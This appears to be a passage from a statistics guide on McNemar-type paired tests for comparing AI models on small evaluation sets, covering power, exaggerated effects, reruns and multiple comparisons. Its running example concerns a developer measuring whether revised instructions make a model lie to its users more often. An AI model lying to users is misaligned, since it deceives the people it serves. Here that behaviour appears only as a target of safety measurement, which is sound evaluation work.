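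The disagreement is about which repetitions should count when calculating an error rate. Mid-p treats a 7–1 split as significant. If the null hypothesis is true, 7.0% of evaluations with eight discordant pairs produce a split at least that lopsided, so mid-p's error rate among those evaluations exceeds 5%. With 16 discordant pairs, its error rate is 7.7%. Its overall error rate stays below 5% because the rate is lower at other counts, such as seven pairs (1.6%) and ten pairs (2.1%). In the evaluation with 40 items and a 20% chance of discordance, mid-p has an overall error rate of 3.8%, compared with 1.9% for the exact test.

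A defender of the exact test can reply that the number of discordant pairs is known once the data are in, so someone with eight such pairs gains little from knowing that the error rate would have been lower with seven. The test's guarantee also holds for any mix of easy and hard items, as long as the items are independent. The evidence for mid-p comes from calculations and simulations, and Fagerland and colleagues assumed that every pair has the same outcome probabilities, which is rarely true of items in an AI evaluation.

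On the other side, the number of discordant pairs varies by chance from run to run. Over hundreds of evaluations, a developer's false positive rate averages over all the counts that occur, and with the exact test at the 5% level it may be only 1% or 2%. It would be more honest for a developer who wants a 1% rate to set that level, and if 5% is acceptable, the exact test wastes part of a scarce and expensive data set. This matters most where missing an effect would be harmful, for example when the outcome is a model lying to its user.

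For routine comparisons on a few dozen items, the second argument seems stronger, because good evidence supports the mid-p test and it modestly increases power. The exact test is easier to defend when a contested claim depends on a single result, because nobody can then attribute the finding to a lenient test.

*Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how differences in the way people write affect AI agents that handle email, argues for the exact test over another alternative, the bootstrap. The bootstrap repeatedly draws items from the set at random with replacement and checks how often the average difference changes sign. With few discordant pairs, it can give a p-value that is much too small. If four pairs out of 40 items are discordant and all favour the same condition, the bootstrap p-value is about 0.03, while the exact value is 0.125. Small counts were common in the study, where the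 median number of discordant pairs across 114 comparisons was 18, and 20 comparisons had fewer than ten. Arawjo's simulations also support the concern, since the ordinary bootstrap had an error rate of 11% in its worst cell and another variant had 19%, which is too high to attribute to noise. This is a good reason to avoid the bootstrap in small sets, but it does not favour the exact test over mid-p.

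### The rule of 25 discordant pairs

Many researchers follow a rule of thumb and use the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected formula for 25 or more. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares two ways of running a robot's control policy, calls this standard practice. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) applies the same rule when it compares methods for detecting AI-written text. Chandrahas (2026) built the rule into *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models. The medical statistics program MedCalc also switches at 25. SimFIT, another statistics program, warns its users at 20 or fewer, which suggests that the cutoff is a convention.

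The rule uses the exact test when there are few pairs, because the chi-square distribution then approximates the binomial poorly, and switches to chi-square when there are many, because the exact calculation was once laborious. A computer now does that calculation instantly for any number of pairs, so the rule is largely unnecessary. It also doesn't reduce conservatism, because both tests are conservative. For an 18–7 split, which is at the boundary, the exact p-value is 0.043 and the corrected chi-square p-value is 0.046, so switching tests there changes little.

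Switching to the formula without the correction would be worse than either, because a weaker result could be significant when a stronger one is not. A 17–7 split has 24 discordant pairs and an exact p-value of 0.064. An 18–8 split has 26 discordant pairs and is slightly less lopsided, but the uncorrected formula gives a p-value of 0.0499.

Other evaluations use one version throughout. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* applies the correction to every comparison, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study with 164 programming problems, leaves it out. Some researchers may have applied the correction without choosing to, because R's built-in function for the McNemar test applies it by default.

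The versions of the test can disagree however many pairs there are. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined a gap on a public leaderboard between two small open models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. Gemma led by 0.46 percentage points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Of the 544 discordant pairs, 295 favoured Gemma and 249 favoured Llama. McNemar's formula and mid-p both give a p-value of 0.049, while the exact test gives 0.054. The corrected formula, which would apply under the rule of 25, also gives 0.054.

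The choice of p-value does not change the evidence in this case. If just one of those 544 questions had gone the other way, the uncorrected p-value would have been 0.059. Kotawala compared four methods on seven close pairs of models, and this was the only pair on which they disagreed. In separate simulations with 500 items, the exact test had a median power of 76% and mid-p 79%. The guarantee therefore sacrifices a smaller share of power in larger sets, but whether a result near the cut-off is significant can still depend on the method.

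### The splits on which the choice matters

In a small evaluation, it is possible to list every case in which the choice changes the verdict. With up to 24 discordant pairs, the exact and mid-p versions disagree at the 0.05 level on only eight splits:

| Split | Exact | Mid-p | Large-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 7–1 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| 9–2 | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
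| 11–3 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| 12–4 | 0.077 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| 14–5 | 0.064 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| 16–6 | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| 17–7 | 0.064 | 0.043 | 0.041 |

This table includes the airway study, the myeloma study, Fay's example, and Yang and Wang's experiment with clarified beam questions, in which all five changes went towards rejection. The mid-p test lowers the minimum number of discordant pairs needed for significance from six to five, so Yang and Wang's result would have been significant with it.

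Mid-p and the large-sample formula agree on whether a split is significant at the 0.05 level for every split in this range except 4–0 and 15–6. For these, the formula gives p-values of 0.046 and 0.0495, while mid-p gives 0.063 and 0.052. If the null hypothesis is true, four discordant pairs all fall on the same side 12.5% of the time, so the formula is too lenient for a 4–0 split.

In the example with 40 scenarios and a 14–1 split, the choice of test makes no practical difference. The exact p-value is 0.001, the mid-p value is 0.0005, and the large-sample formula gives 0.0008 without the continuity correction and 0.002 with it.

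Researchers should still state which version they will use before they see the data. Picking the most favourable one afterwards would do limited harm by itself, since even the most lenient version had an error rate of at most 5.4% in the scenarios of Fagerland and colleagues. The harm is greater when combined with other choices made after seeing the data. A researcher who also switches to a one-sided test after seeing the direction can get a mid-p value of 0.031 from a 4–0 split, although a split that lopsided, in either direction, occurs by chance in one of eight evaluations with four discordant pairs.

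Choosing the test version after seeing the results can also hide an effect. A developer who wants to find no increase in lying could report the exact p-value of 0.070 for a 7–1 split and call the change non-significant, then use mid-p when the same split shows an improvement. Fixing the version in advance prevents both. Publishing b and c as well lets readers calculate the other versions and check whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

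## What a few dozen pairs can detect, and how significant results exaggerate

Switching from the exact test to the mid-p version adds a little power, but power depends much more on how many discordant pairs an evaluation produces and how unevenly the true effect splits them between the two conditions. Adding items helps mainly because it adds discordant pairs.

### Power for a given number of discordant pairs

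With 15 discordant pairs, the exact test rejects at a split of 12–3 or more lopsided. Suppose the change from A to B has a real effect, and each discordant pair has a 65% chance of favouring B. The power is then the probability that 12, 13, 14 or 15 of the pairs favour B:

P(X ≥ 12) = 0.111 + 0.048 + 0.013 + 0.002 ≈ 0.17

A split of 12–3 or wider in favour of A would also be significant, but its probability is only 0.05%. An evaluation like this would miss the effect about five times out of six. Power would be 46% if the true share favouring B were 75%, and 82% if it were 85%.

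The same calculation in reverse gives the true share needed for 80% power. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) did this in *Qistas*, a plan for testing whether language models treat social groups evenly. Siu and colleagues did it too, and the two sets of figures agree. The last column converts the share into a difference in rates for the 45 items Siu and colleagues used.

| Discordant pairs | Least lopsided significant split | True share for 80% power | As a difference, 45 items |
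|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | 96% | 12.4 points |
| 10 | 9–1 | 92% | 18.5 points |
| 15 | 12–3 | 84% | 22.9 points |
| 20 | 15–5 | 80% | 26.6 points |
| 25 | 18–7 | 77% | 30.0 points |
| 30 | 21–9 | 75% | 33.3 points |
| 45 | 30–15 | 71% | 42.4 points |

Because samples vary, an evaluation can reliably detect an effect only if the true share of discordant pairs favouring B is higher than the smallest share that reaches significance. If the true share is 80%, the expected split of 15 discordant pairs is 12–3, which is just significant, but 35% of evaluations will have a less lopsided split and miss the effect.

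The last column is the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect the design would detect with 80% power. It rises with the number of discordant pairs because changes in the opposite direction add noise, although the required share falls. A net gain of nine items is significant if the split is 12–3, but not if it is 27–18.

### Power before the data are in

Nobody knows the number of discordant pairs in advance, so a power calculation for a planned evaluation has to average over it:

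power = sum over m of P(m discordant pairs) × P(significant split, given m)

If the items are independent draws from a larger pool, both probabilities are binomial. The calculation needs only the number of items, the chance that an item is positive only under A, and the chance that it is positive only under B. Fay provides an R function for it and gives the example of 100 pairs with chances of 50% and 30%. About 80 of the pairs would be discordant, but only 62.5% of those would favour the better condition, so the power is 57%.

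The table below applies the calculation to the developer with 40 scenarios, for four possible true effects.

| Positive only under A | Positive only under B | True difference | Expected discordant pairs | Share favouring B | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20 points | 8 | 100% | 84% |
| 10% | 30% | 20 points | 16 | 75% | 44% |
| 20% | 40% | 20 points | 24 | 67% | 29% |
| 5% | 15% | 10 points | 8 | 75% | 17% |

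The number of scenarios is the same in every row, but the power ranges from 17% to 84%. A true difference of 20 points is easy to detect if the revised instructions only add lies, but hard to detect if they also remove many. Readers can therefore learn little about what an evaluation could have detected from the fact that it had 40 items.

### A formula for the number of items

R. J. Connor published an approximate sample-size formula for paired studies in 1987. Let d be the discordance rate, meaning the share of items expected to become discordant pairs, and δ the true difference in rates. In the version that Kotawala uses, the number of items needed for 80% power at the 0.05 level is

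N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

The term d − δ² is the variance of the paired scores (+1, −1 or 0), as in the example with 40 scenarios. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the target power. Halving the difference that researchers want to detect roughly quadruples the number of items they need.

For a 20-point difference and a 40% discordance rate, the formula gives 71 items. Because it relies on the normal approximation, it somewhat underestimates how many items the exact test needs. At 40 items, the approximation gives a power of 56%, while the exact calculation in the table gives 44%. Researchers planning a small evaluation should use the exact calculation, or at least add a margin to the formula's result.

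A developer has to guess the discordance rate, and the number of items needed depends heavily on that guess. Suppose they expect success rates of 50% under A and 70% under B. The discordance rate could then be anywhere from 20%, if every change is in the same direction, to 80%, if the two conditions succeed on different items as often as possible. The formula gives 32 items in the first case and 150 in the second. If the two outcomes on an item were unrelated, the discordance rate would be 50% and the formula would give 91 items.

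The discordance rate is hard to guess, as the results of Siu and colleagues show. In one family of scenarios, the right response did not depend on who had written a document, yet adding a label with the author's name changed the outcome on 15 of 45 items for MiMo v2.5 Pro. It changed none for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding a list of the user's permissions, which did matter to the right response, produced from 3 to 30 discordant pairs depending on the model. A pilot run on the same model is a better guide than results from another model, although a pilot with ten items will estimate the rate poorly. It is safer to calculate power for a range of discordance rates, as Alseelawi and Aljumaily did.

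A developer who can keep producing items could instead set a target number of discordant pairs and add items until reaching it. The test remains valid as long as the decision to stop depends only on the number of discordant pairs, not on which condition did better in them. Under the null hypothesis, each discordant pair is still equally likely to favour either condition.

### How much pairing saves

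Kotawala compared the paired formula with a formula for two separate groups, using public results for five open models on four benchmarks, which gave 40 comparisons. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items per model. The ratios ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, with the middle half between 1.60 and 2.75.

How much pairing reduces the variance depends on the correlation ρ between the two models' scores, which is high when the models succeed and fail on the same items. When the two models' rates are similar, the ratio of unpaired to paired variance is close to 1/(1 − ρ), so a factor of 2.15 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. In the example with 40 scenarios, where the unwanted behaviour was rare under A, pairing reduced the variance by only 13%. Pairing should therefore help less in safety evaluations of rare behaviour than in comparisons of two similar models on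 a standard benchmark.

Kotawala also tested the paired formula on real data. For three pairs of models that differed by 6 to 10 points, random subsets of the recommended size gave significant results in 80% to 83% of 1,000 trials.

Many power calculators handle only separate groups, so a user with paired items may take the answer for one group and multiply it by 1 − ρ. Kotawala shows that with three standard tools, including G*Power and an R package, this gives about half the correct number. For rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, it gives 515 items instead of 1,028. The result is too small because a difference between two models contains noise from both, which the shortcut leaves out.

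### Evaluations that calculated their own limits

Few evaluations report the smallest effect they could have detected, but several from 2026 did. Siu and colleagues ran 270 McNemar tests on sets of 45 items and reported a minimum detectable effect for each test, based on the observed number of discordant pairs. Of the 136 significant results, 127 met or exceeded that minimum. Siu and colleagues advise caution with the other nine.

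One of them comes from GPT-5.4 on the memo scenarios. When the researchers added a permissions list, the model passed eight items it had failed when given no added information, and failed one it had passed. The pass rate rose by 15.6 points (p = 0.039), but the minimum detectable effect with nine discordant pairs was 16.3 points. A significant result can fall below the minimum detectable effect because significance and power are different criteria. An 8–1 split is lopsided enough to reject the null hypothesis, but if the true effect were 15.6 points, an evaluation with nine discordant pairs would detect it only 74% of the time.

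This is common near the cut-off. With nine or more discordant pairs, the least lopsided significant split always falls below the minimum detectable effect. The nine flagged results also have the largest p-values among the significant results, from 0.021 to 0.039, so the flag works mostly as a stricter significance level. It is a good reason to doubt the size of the effect, but not separate evidence that the effect is absent.

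Alseelawi and Aljumaily calculated what their study could detect before running any model. Part of the study uses pairs of ordinary requests that differ only in the social group they mention, to check whether a model refuses one more often than the other. They originally planned 30 pairs. Assuming 30% would be discordant, they expected nine discordant pairs, enough to detect only a split of 91:9 or more extreme, so they raised the number to 50. That gives 15 discordant pairs and a detectable split of 84:16. The test would still usually miss a 75:25 split, in which the model refuses one group three times as often as the other among the discordant pairs. Detecting that split takes about 30 discordant pairs, which 50 pairs would produce only if 60% of them were discordant.

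That plan's true detection limits are even wider, because the figures assume a single test at the 0.05 level. The plan adjusts for many tests and counts a finding as supported only if it is significant in two complete runs. If each run had 80% power after the adjustment, the chance of a significant result in both could be as low as 60%.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) examines methods that check an AI model's answer and replace it if it seems unreliable. The main comparison used 60 arithmetic problems and 60 tasks in a simulated house. The exact test cannot reach significance with fewer than six discordant pairs, so an observed improvement on either set must be at least 10 points to be significant. Even if a method never replaced a right answer with a wrong one, power would be 8% for a true improvement of 5 points, 56% for 10 points and 90% for 15 points. Even then, detecting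 a 5-point improvement with 80% power would take 157 items.

With 60 tasks, an observed difference below 10 points can't be significant, but a smaller true effect can still produce a significant result, even though Sethi calls such effects unreachable. A method that truly fixes 5% of tasks has an 8% chance of fixing six or more of the 60 by luck. When it does, the observed improvement is at least 10 points, at least twice the true one. These significant results average about 11 points.

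The number of baseline errors also limits what a comparison can detect. In one of Sethi's tests, the model's initial answers to the 60 arithmetic problems included only four mistakes, so a method that only corrects mistakes could produce at most four discordant pairs. Even if it corrected all four, the p-value would be 0.125. Sethi points out that researchers can check this before they spend anything on the comparison.

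The same limit applies to tests of safety measures. In the 40-scenario example, the unwanted behaviour appeared in 3 scenarios under the normal instructions, so even a safeguard that eliminated it completely could not produce a significant result on that set. If a safeguard stops the behaviour in half of the scenarios where it would otherwise occur and never causes it elsewhere, the developer needs about 15 scenarios that show the behaviour under the normal instructions for 80% power. Choosing scenarios that provoke the behaviour more often would help more than adding scenarios at random.

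### Why significant results exaggerate

A design with low power also exaggerates the effects it does detect. In the earlier evaluation with 15 discordant pairs and a true share of 65%, only splits of at least 12–3 are significant, so every significant result in the right direction shows a share of at least 80%. The average of the four possible splits, weighted by their probabilities, is 83%. That corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1, while the true odds are 1.9 to 1.

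The true difference in this case is about 11 percentage points. With 40 scenarios, the smallest significant difference is 9 in 40, or 22.5 points, and the average significant one is about 25 points. Any significant estimate would therefore be more than twice the true difference.

The table shows how the exaggeration depends on the true share, with 15 discordant pairs throughout.

| True share favouring B | True odds | Power | Average share in significant results | Corresponding odds | Significant results in the wrong direction |
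|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | 5% | 82% | 4.5 | 13% |
| 65% | 1.9 | 17% | 83% | 4.9 | 0.3% |
| 75% | 3.0 | 46% | 85% | 5.6 | under 0.01% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 82% | 88% | 7.5 | under 0.01% |

For the 55% row, the average uses the share of whichever condition each significant result favours. The averages barely change from one row to the next. A reader who sees a significant result with a share of 83% can't tell from that share whether the true one is 60% or 80%, because the cut-off has removed all the smaller values.

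Andrew Gelman and John Carlin described these problems in a 2014 paper, *Beyond Power Calculations*. They called an exaggerated estimate a type M (magnitude) error and an estimate with the wrong sign a type S (sign) error. They recommended calculating both risks from a plausible effect size based on outside information, because a small study's own estimate is in doubt. In the table, type S errors become a real concern only when the true effect is tiny, but type M errors are substantial even at 46% power.

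The exaggeration comes from publishing or acting on only the significant results, not from the test. Across all evaluations of this kind, significant or not, the average share is 65%, as it should be, and the non-significant ones average 61%. If a developer reports every comparison, including its discordant counts, the record as a whole is no longer distorted, though any single significant result may still be too large.

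Exaggerated results also lead to follow-up studies that are too small. If a developer trusted the reported share of 83%, another evaluation with 15 discordant pairs would appear to have 76% power. With a true share of 65%, it would have only 17%. The replication would probably fail, and people might wrongly conclude that the original effect was a fluke.

The 14–1 split in the example with 40 scenarios is less vulnerable to exaggeration. A split that lopsided in favour of B would occur only 1.4% of the time if the true share were 65%, but 32% of the time if it were 85%. The true share is therefore probably high, and at high shares the exaggeration is mild. It is still reasonable to expect a somewhat smaller effect in a repetition.

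*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) shows how unstable estimates can be even with 200 items. The study tests methods for choosing which frames a model sees, and what text accompanies them, when it answers questions about long videos. Lin made four comparisons on a subset of 200 questions and repeated them on all 900. Three differences were between 1.6 and 3.8 times larger on the subset. The fourth changed sign, from −3.0 to +0.6 points.

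Part of the gap could come from tuning, since Lin had developed the methods on those 200 questions. But Lin also drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions for one comparison, in which a frame-selection method led by 1.2 points on the full set. The difference had the opposite sign in 35.8% of the subsets and was significant in only 2.8%. These reversals are far more common than the type S errors in the table above because they include non-significant results. The original subset had 37 discordant pairs, so the minimum detectable effect was 8.5 points. With that many pairs, a significant result requires a split of at least 25–12, a difference of 6.5 points, which is more than five times the difference on the full set. According to Lin, papers in this field typically report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions.

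Dallas Card and colleagues argued in 2020, in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, that comparisons between language systems were routinely underpowered. The models they discussed are long obsolete, but test sets of a few dozen expensive tasks have made the problem worse.

### Reading a result that is not significant

If the true share is 65%, an evaluation with 15 discordant pairs gives a non-significant result 83% of the time. If there is no effect, it does so 96.5% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore only 1.2 times as likely without an effect as with a true share of 65%, so it hardly helps to distinguish the two. It is better evidence against a strong effect. A true share of 85% would give a non-significant result only 18% of the time, so such a result is 5.4 times as likely without an effect.

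The split is more informative than whether the result is significant. An 11–4 split is not significant (p = 0.118), but it is 4.3 times as likely if the true share is 65% as if it is 50%. A developer who reported it as "no effect" would be choosing the hypothesis that the data support less. An 8–7 split favours the null hypothesis over a 65% share, but only by a factor of 1.5.

A small observed difference can reflect a lack of sensitivity even when a comparison has many discordant pairs. Siu and colleagues suggest that it instead reflects a small or absent effect, but their results for MiMo v2.5 Pro do not support this. The 15 discordant pairs split 8–7, a difference of 2.2 points on 45 items, and the minimum detectable effect was 22.9 points. With a true effect of 10 points, 65% of the 15 discordant pairs would be expected to favor one side, and the evaluation would have detected the effect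 only 17% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −13.3 to +20.0 points, which is compatible with a substantial effect in either direction.

They make the opposite mistake in calling comparisons with five or fewer discordant pairs statistically uninformative. Such comparisons can't show whether an effect exists, but they limit its size. If a change altered 30% of outcomes, an evaluation with 45 items would almost certainly have produced more than five discordant pairs. Sethi uses a bound for the case in which no outcome changes on n independent items. With 95% confidence, the true discordance rate is then at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and the difference between the two conditions can't be larger than that. For 45 items the bound is 6.4%. The author label produced no discordant pairs for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the scenarios where the author was irrelevant, so if those items were a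 random sample, any effect on similar items would probably be smaller than 6.4 points.

A null result may also occur because the treatment was never applied. Three of Sethi's methods were supposed to replace doubtful answers, but they replaced none on the 60 arithmetic problems, so the comparison did not test whether replacing answers helps. Sethi recommends reporting how often a method intervenes. Lin found that a test of adding speech transcripts to the model's instructions had added no text on two sets of videos, because nobody had produced the transcripts.

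Some researchers recalculate power after a non-significant result, treating the observed effect as the true one. John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey explained in *The Abuse of Power* (2001) that this adds nothing, because for a given test "observed power" is just another way of writing the p-value. With 15 discordant pairs, observed power is 4% for an 8–7 split, 40% for 11–4, 65% for 12–3 and 99% for 14–1, rising as the p-value falls. It can also mislead, because people tend to treat a null result with higher power as stronger evidence of no effect. The 11–4 split has ten times the observed power of the 8–7 split, but it is better evidence that an effect exists.

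Kotawala divides the number of items in the test by the number needed to detect the observed difference, and acknowledges that for a single comparison this ratio contains no more information than the p-value. The ratio is 1 when the large-sample test statistic is 2.80, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. At a p-value of 0.05, it is about half. The ratio helps with planning because it shows how much larger a new test set would have to be if the observed difference were real. To help interpret a null result, a power calculation should use an effect size chosen independently of the observed difference, such as the smallest increase in lying that would stop a release.

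Researchers who want to show that a difference is negligible need an equivalence test. They choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then test whether they can rule out anything larger in either direction. The usual test requires the 90% confidence interval to lie within those limits. On all 900 questions, Lin's interval for the frame-selection method ran from −1.2 to +3.7 points, which ruled out a difference of 5 points but not one of 3. With a 20% discordance rate, the large-sample interval fits within 5 points of zero only if the set has at least 217 items, even if the discordant pairs split evenly. With 40 items and a 4–4 split, it extends about 12 points in each direction.

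## When a significant result shows that an effect exists

In the example with 40 scenarios, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.001. If a few assumptions hold, this is good evidence that the revised instructions changed the model's behaviour in those scenarios, even though there are only 40 and the developer wrote them by hand. It doesn't show how large the change would be in other scenarios.

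### The argument, premise by premise

1. Suppose that switching from A to B changes nothing on any item.
2. If the model answers each item afresh under each condition, an item is then as likely to be positive only under A as only under B, however hard it is.
3. If outcomes on different items are also independent, the exact p-value is valid.
4. With a p-value of 0.001, either something very unlikely has happened or a premise is false. If the developer can vouch for the other premises, the false one is probably that the change did nothing.

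None of these steps requires a random sample of items, because the randomness comes from the model's answers. The developer can write every scenario by hand and favour those that seem likely to provoke lying, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the results of the runs being compared. Siu and colleagues could therefore test hand-written scenarios and limit their claims to those scenarios.

Kotawala instead assumes that the items are a random sample from a larger population, and argues that otherwise the gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity and needs no test. That is true if a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because a single discordant pair would then prove that the change matters on that item. But language models vary their answers, so part of any observed gap is due to chance.

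*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Only prediction noise matters for a claim about one specific set of questions. Wang thinks such claims are rarely the goal, because most evaluations are meant to measure an ability that extends beyond their questions. Safety evaluations are sometimes an exception. If new instructions make a model lie in scenarios where it used to be honest, the developer has a reason to investigate, however unusual those scenarios are.

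### When only the average effect is zero

Rejecting the null hypothesis in step 1 shows only that the change affected at least one item. Developers usually want to know whether it raised the rate overall. The null hypothesis for that question is that the average effect on the set is zero, even if the change helps on some items and hurts on others. Statisticians call this a *weak null*, and the hypothesis of no effect on any item a *sharp null*.

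Under the weak null, individual items may favor A or B, so a discordant pair is no longer equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test is still conservative. If an item is positive with probability p under A and r under B, the variance of its paired score is the probability that it is discordant minus (r − p)². The test omits the (r − p)² term, so it overstates the variance whenever p and r differ.

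For example, suppose B raises the rate from 20% to 60% on 20 items and lowers it from 60% to 20% on another 20. The difference c − b then has a mean of zero and a variance of 16, but the test assumes a variance of about 22. At a stated level of 5%, the large-sample version would reject only about 2% of the time.

This argument is approximate, but there is an exact proof for a related design, in which a coin toss decides which member of each pair gets the treatment. *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) proves that the exact McNemar test keeps its stated error rate in this design when the average effect is zero, even if individual effects are not. The proof needs yes/no outcomes, and the paper gives an example with other outcomes in which the same kind of test rejects too often.

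The result is useful because the obvious way to test a weak null is much stricter. In *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, Wilson (2026; not the Wilson of the interval) follows the principle that rejecting such a hypothesis means rejecting every way it could be true. One example has 1,000 pairs, of which 70 favour the treatment and 30 favour the control. The one-sided p-value is 0.00004 under the hypothesis that the treatment affects nobody, but 0.012 under the least favourable mix of helped and harmed subjects with no net benefit to the treated. Sudijono and colleagues show that a single ordinary test is enough when the question is about the average effect over all subjects.

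Their proof doesn't directly apply to AI evaluations, which run the same item under both conditions instead of assigning two subjects to conditions by coin toss. But large-sample results suggest that such tests are cautious. Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, obtain a conservative test of the weak null by dividing the estimated effect by its standard error. *Randomization Inference* (2024) finds that the ordinary test is generally conservative in matched pairs. A significant McNemar result is therefore reasonable evidence that the average rate on the set changed in the observed direction.

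### Random answers and reruns

Most evaluations run each item once under each condition. One run is a noisy measure of how a model handles an item, but the noise doesn't favour either condition, so it lowers power without biasing the test.

The noise between identical runs can be large. Yang and Wang gave two models the same impossible disks twice with the same prompt. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the same verdict on 15 of 18 disks, but Opus 5 did so on only 11. Opus 5 had rejected half of the disks in the first run, and if each of its verdicts had been a coin toss, the two runs would have agreed on about 9. Both models' overall rejection rates still stayed within the 95% intervals from the first run.

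Siu and colleagues provide another measure of this noise. When no information was added, the two versions of each scenario were identical, so a model could pass an item only by responding differently to the same input. This happened on 5.8% of items. The opposite pattern should be about as common by chance, so roughly 12% of identical pairs probably led to different actions.

*MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites evidence that a model's outputs vary even under settings intended to be deterministic, and that gains on small benchmarks can fall within run-to-run variation. The study generated answers three times for each configuration to check that its comparisons were stable.

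A developer should similarly run one condition twice. Comparing the two runs shows how many discordant pairs arise when nothing has changed. These pairs should split about evenly, and a very lopsided split would point to a fault in the procedure.

The rerun can also reveal effects that cancel out. If the change does nothing, the first run of A, the second run of A and the run of B are three interchangeable attempts at each item, so when one differs from the other two, it is B with probability 1/3. Suppose one run differs on 15 of 40 items, and it is B on 12 of them. If the change did nothing, the chance of 12 or more would be about 0.0003. But if six of those 12 changes were towards positive and six towards negative, the split between the first run of A and B could be 7–7, counting two items on which the first run of A was the odd one out. The McNemar p-value would then be 1. Together, the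 two results would show that the change altered many outcomes without moving the overall rate.

Running each item more times also increases power. If every item has a 10% chance of being positive under A and 30% under B, the standard error of the difference on a fixed set of 40 items is 8.7 percentage points with one run per condition and 4.3 points with four. Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging over runs can also help when the claim extends beyond the set. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, averaging lowers the smallest significant difference between typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. With repeated runs, the sign-flip test can use each item's average difference.

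The two conditions should run in the same period, with their runs mixed in random order, because companies can change the model behind a name without notice. Yang and Wang found that Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 disks in their first collection and 13 of 18 with the same prompt about nine days later. Haiku 5.5's rejections rose from 12 to 17. When they tested a clearer rule for declining, they ran the old wording alongside it, and Opus 5's rejections rose from 13 to 17 (p = 0.125). Compared with the earlier baseline, rejections would have risen from 9 to 17. If eight disks had changed to rejection and none had changed back, the p-value would have been 0.008, even though half of the increase had occurred before the wording changed.

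### Items that are not independent

The way an evaluation is run can make its items dependent on each other. Several items may share one conversation, or an agent may leave files behind that affect its next task. A server fault may spoil a whole batch of runs under one condition. The discordant pairs then don't behave like separate coin tosses, even if the change has no effect. Using fresh sessions and a random order prevents most of this.

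Near-duplicate items are a subtler problem. Suppose the 40 scenarios are 8 stories with 5 versions of each, differing only in names and amounts. If every run is fresh, the test is still valid for the sharp null on these exact texts. But a developer who concludes that the new instructions encourage lying is making a claim that goes beyond these 8 stories. For that claim, the items are not independent, because if the instructions clash with a detail in one story, the results for all five versions change together.

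Kotawala uses a standard correction called the *design effect*. With g items in each group and a correlation r between the paired scores of two items in the same group, the variance of the average difference is larger than for independent items by a factor of

1 + (g − 1) × r

With five versions of each story and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 40 scenarios provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. A large-sample test that didn't correct for this would reject a true null hypothesis about 26% of the time instead of 5%. For the 14–1 split, dividing McNemar's statistic by 3 raises the p-value from 0.0008 to about 0.05.

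With so few groups, a sign-flip test on the per-story total differences is safer. Its smallest possible p-value with eight stories is 0.008, and a significant result requires at least six stories.

Grouping matters in large benchmarks too. Kotawala looked at nine pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard of MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. For four of the pairs, the test was too small to detect the observed gap with 80% power. The number rose to six when Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as groups.

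The same reasoning applies to pooling several models. If six models each answer the same 40 items under both conditions, there are 240 pairs of results but only 40 items. Suppose a typing error in the B version of one item makes all six models fail it, and nothing else changes. The pooled data would have a 6–0 split and a p-value of 0.031. The change did affect that item, but six models failing on the same error are no more evidence of a general effect than one model failing on it. Pooling shows whether several models share an effect, but it does not replace more items, so the analysis should group the results by item.

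### Counting every comparison

A developer who makes ten comparisons at the 0.05 level has up to a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent and no effects exist. The chance is usually lower in small sets because the exact test is conservative. At the 1.9% false positive rate found earlier for 40 items with 20% discordance, it would still be about 17%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, a result is significant only if its p-value is at or below 0.005. If all the discordant pairs favour the same condition, reaching that threshold takes nine pairs (p = 0.004), compared with six for a single comparison. The 14–1 split would remain significant with up to 51 comparisons.

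Holm's procedure gives the same protection with more power. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. If that p-value is significant, it compares the next one with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one is not significant. The table shows five comparisons.

| Split | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Significant |
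|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | both |
| 9–0 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | both |
| 10–1 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.017 | Holm only |
| 8–1 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 | neither |
| 8–7 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | neither |

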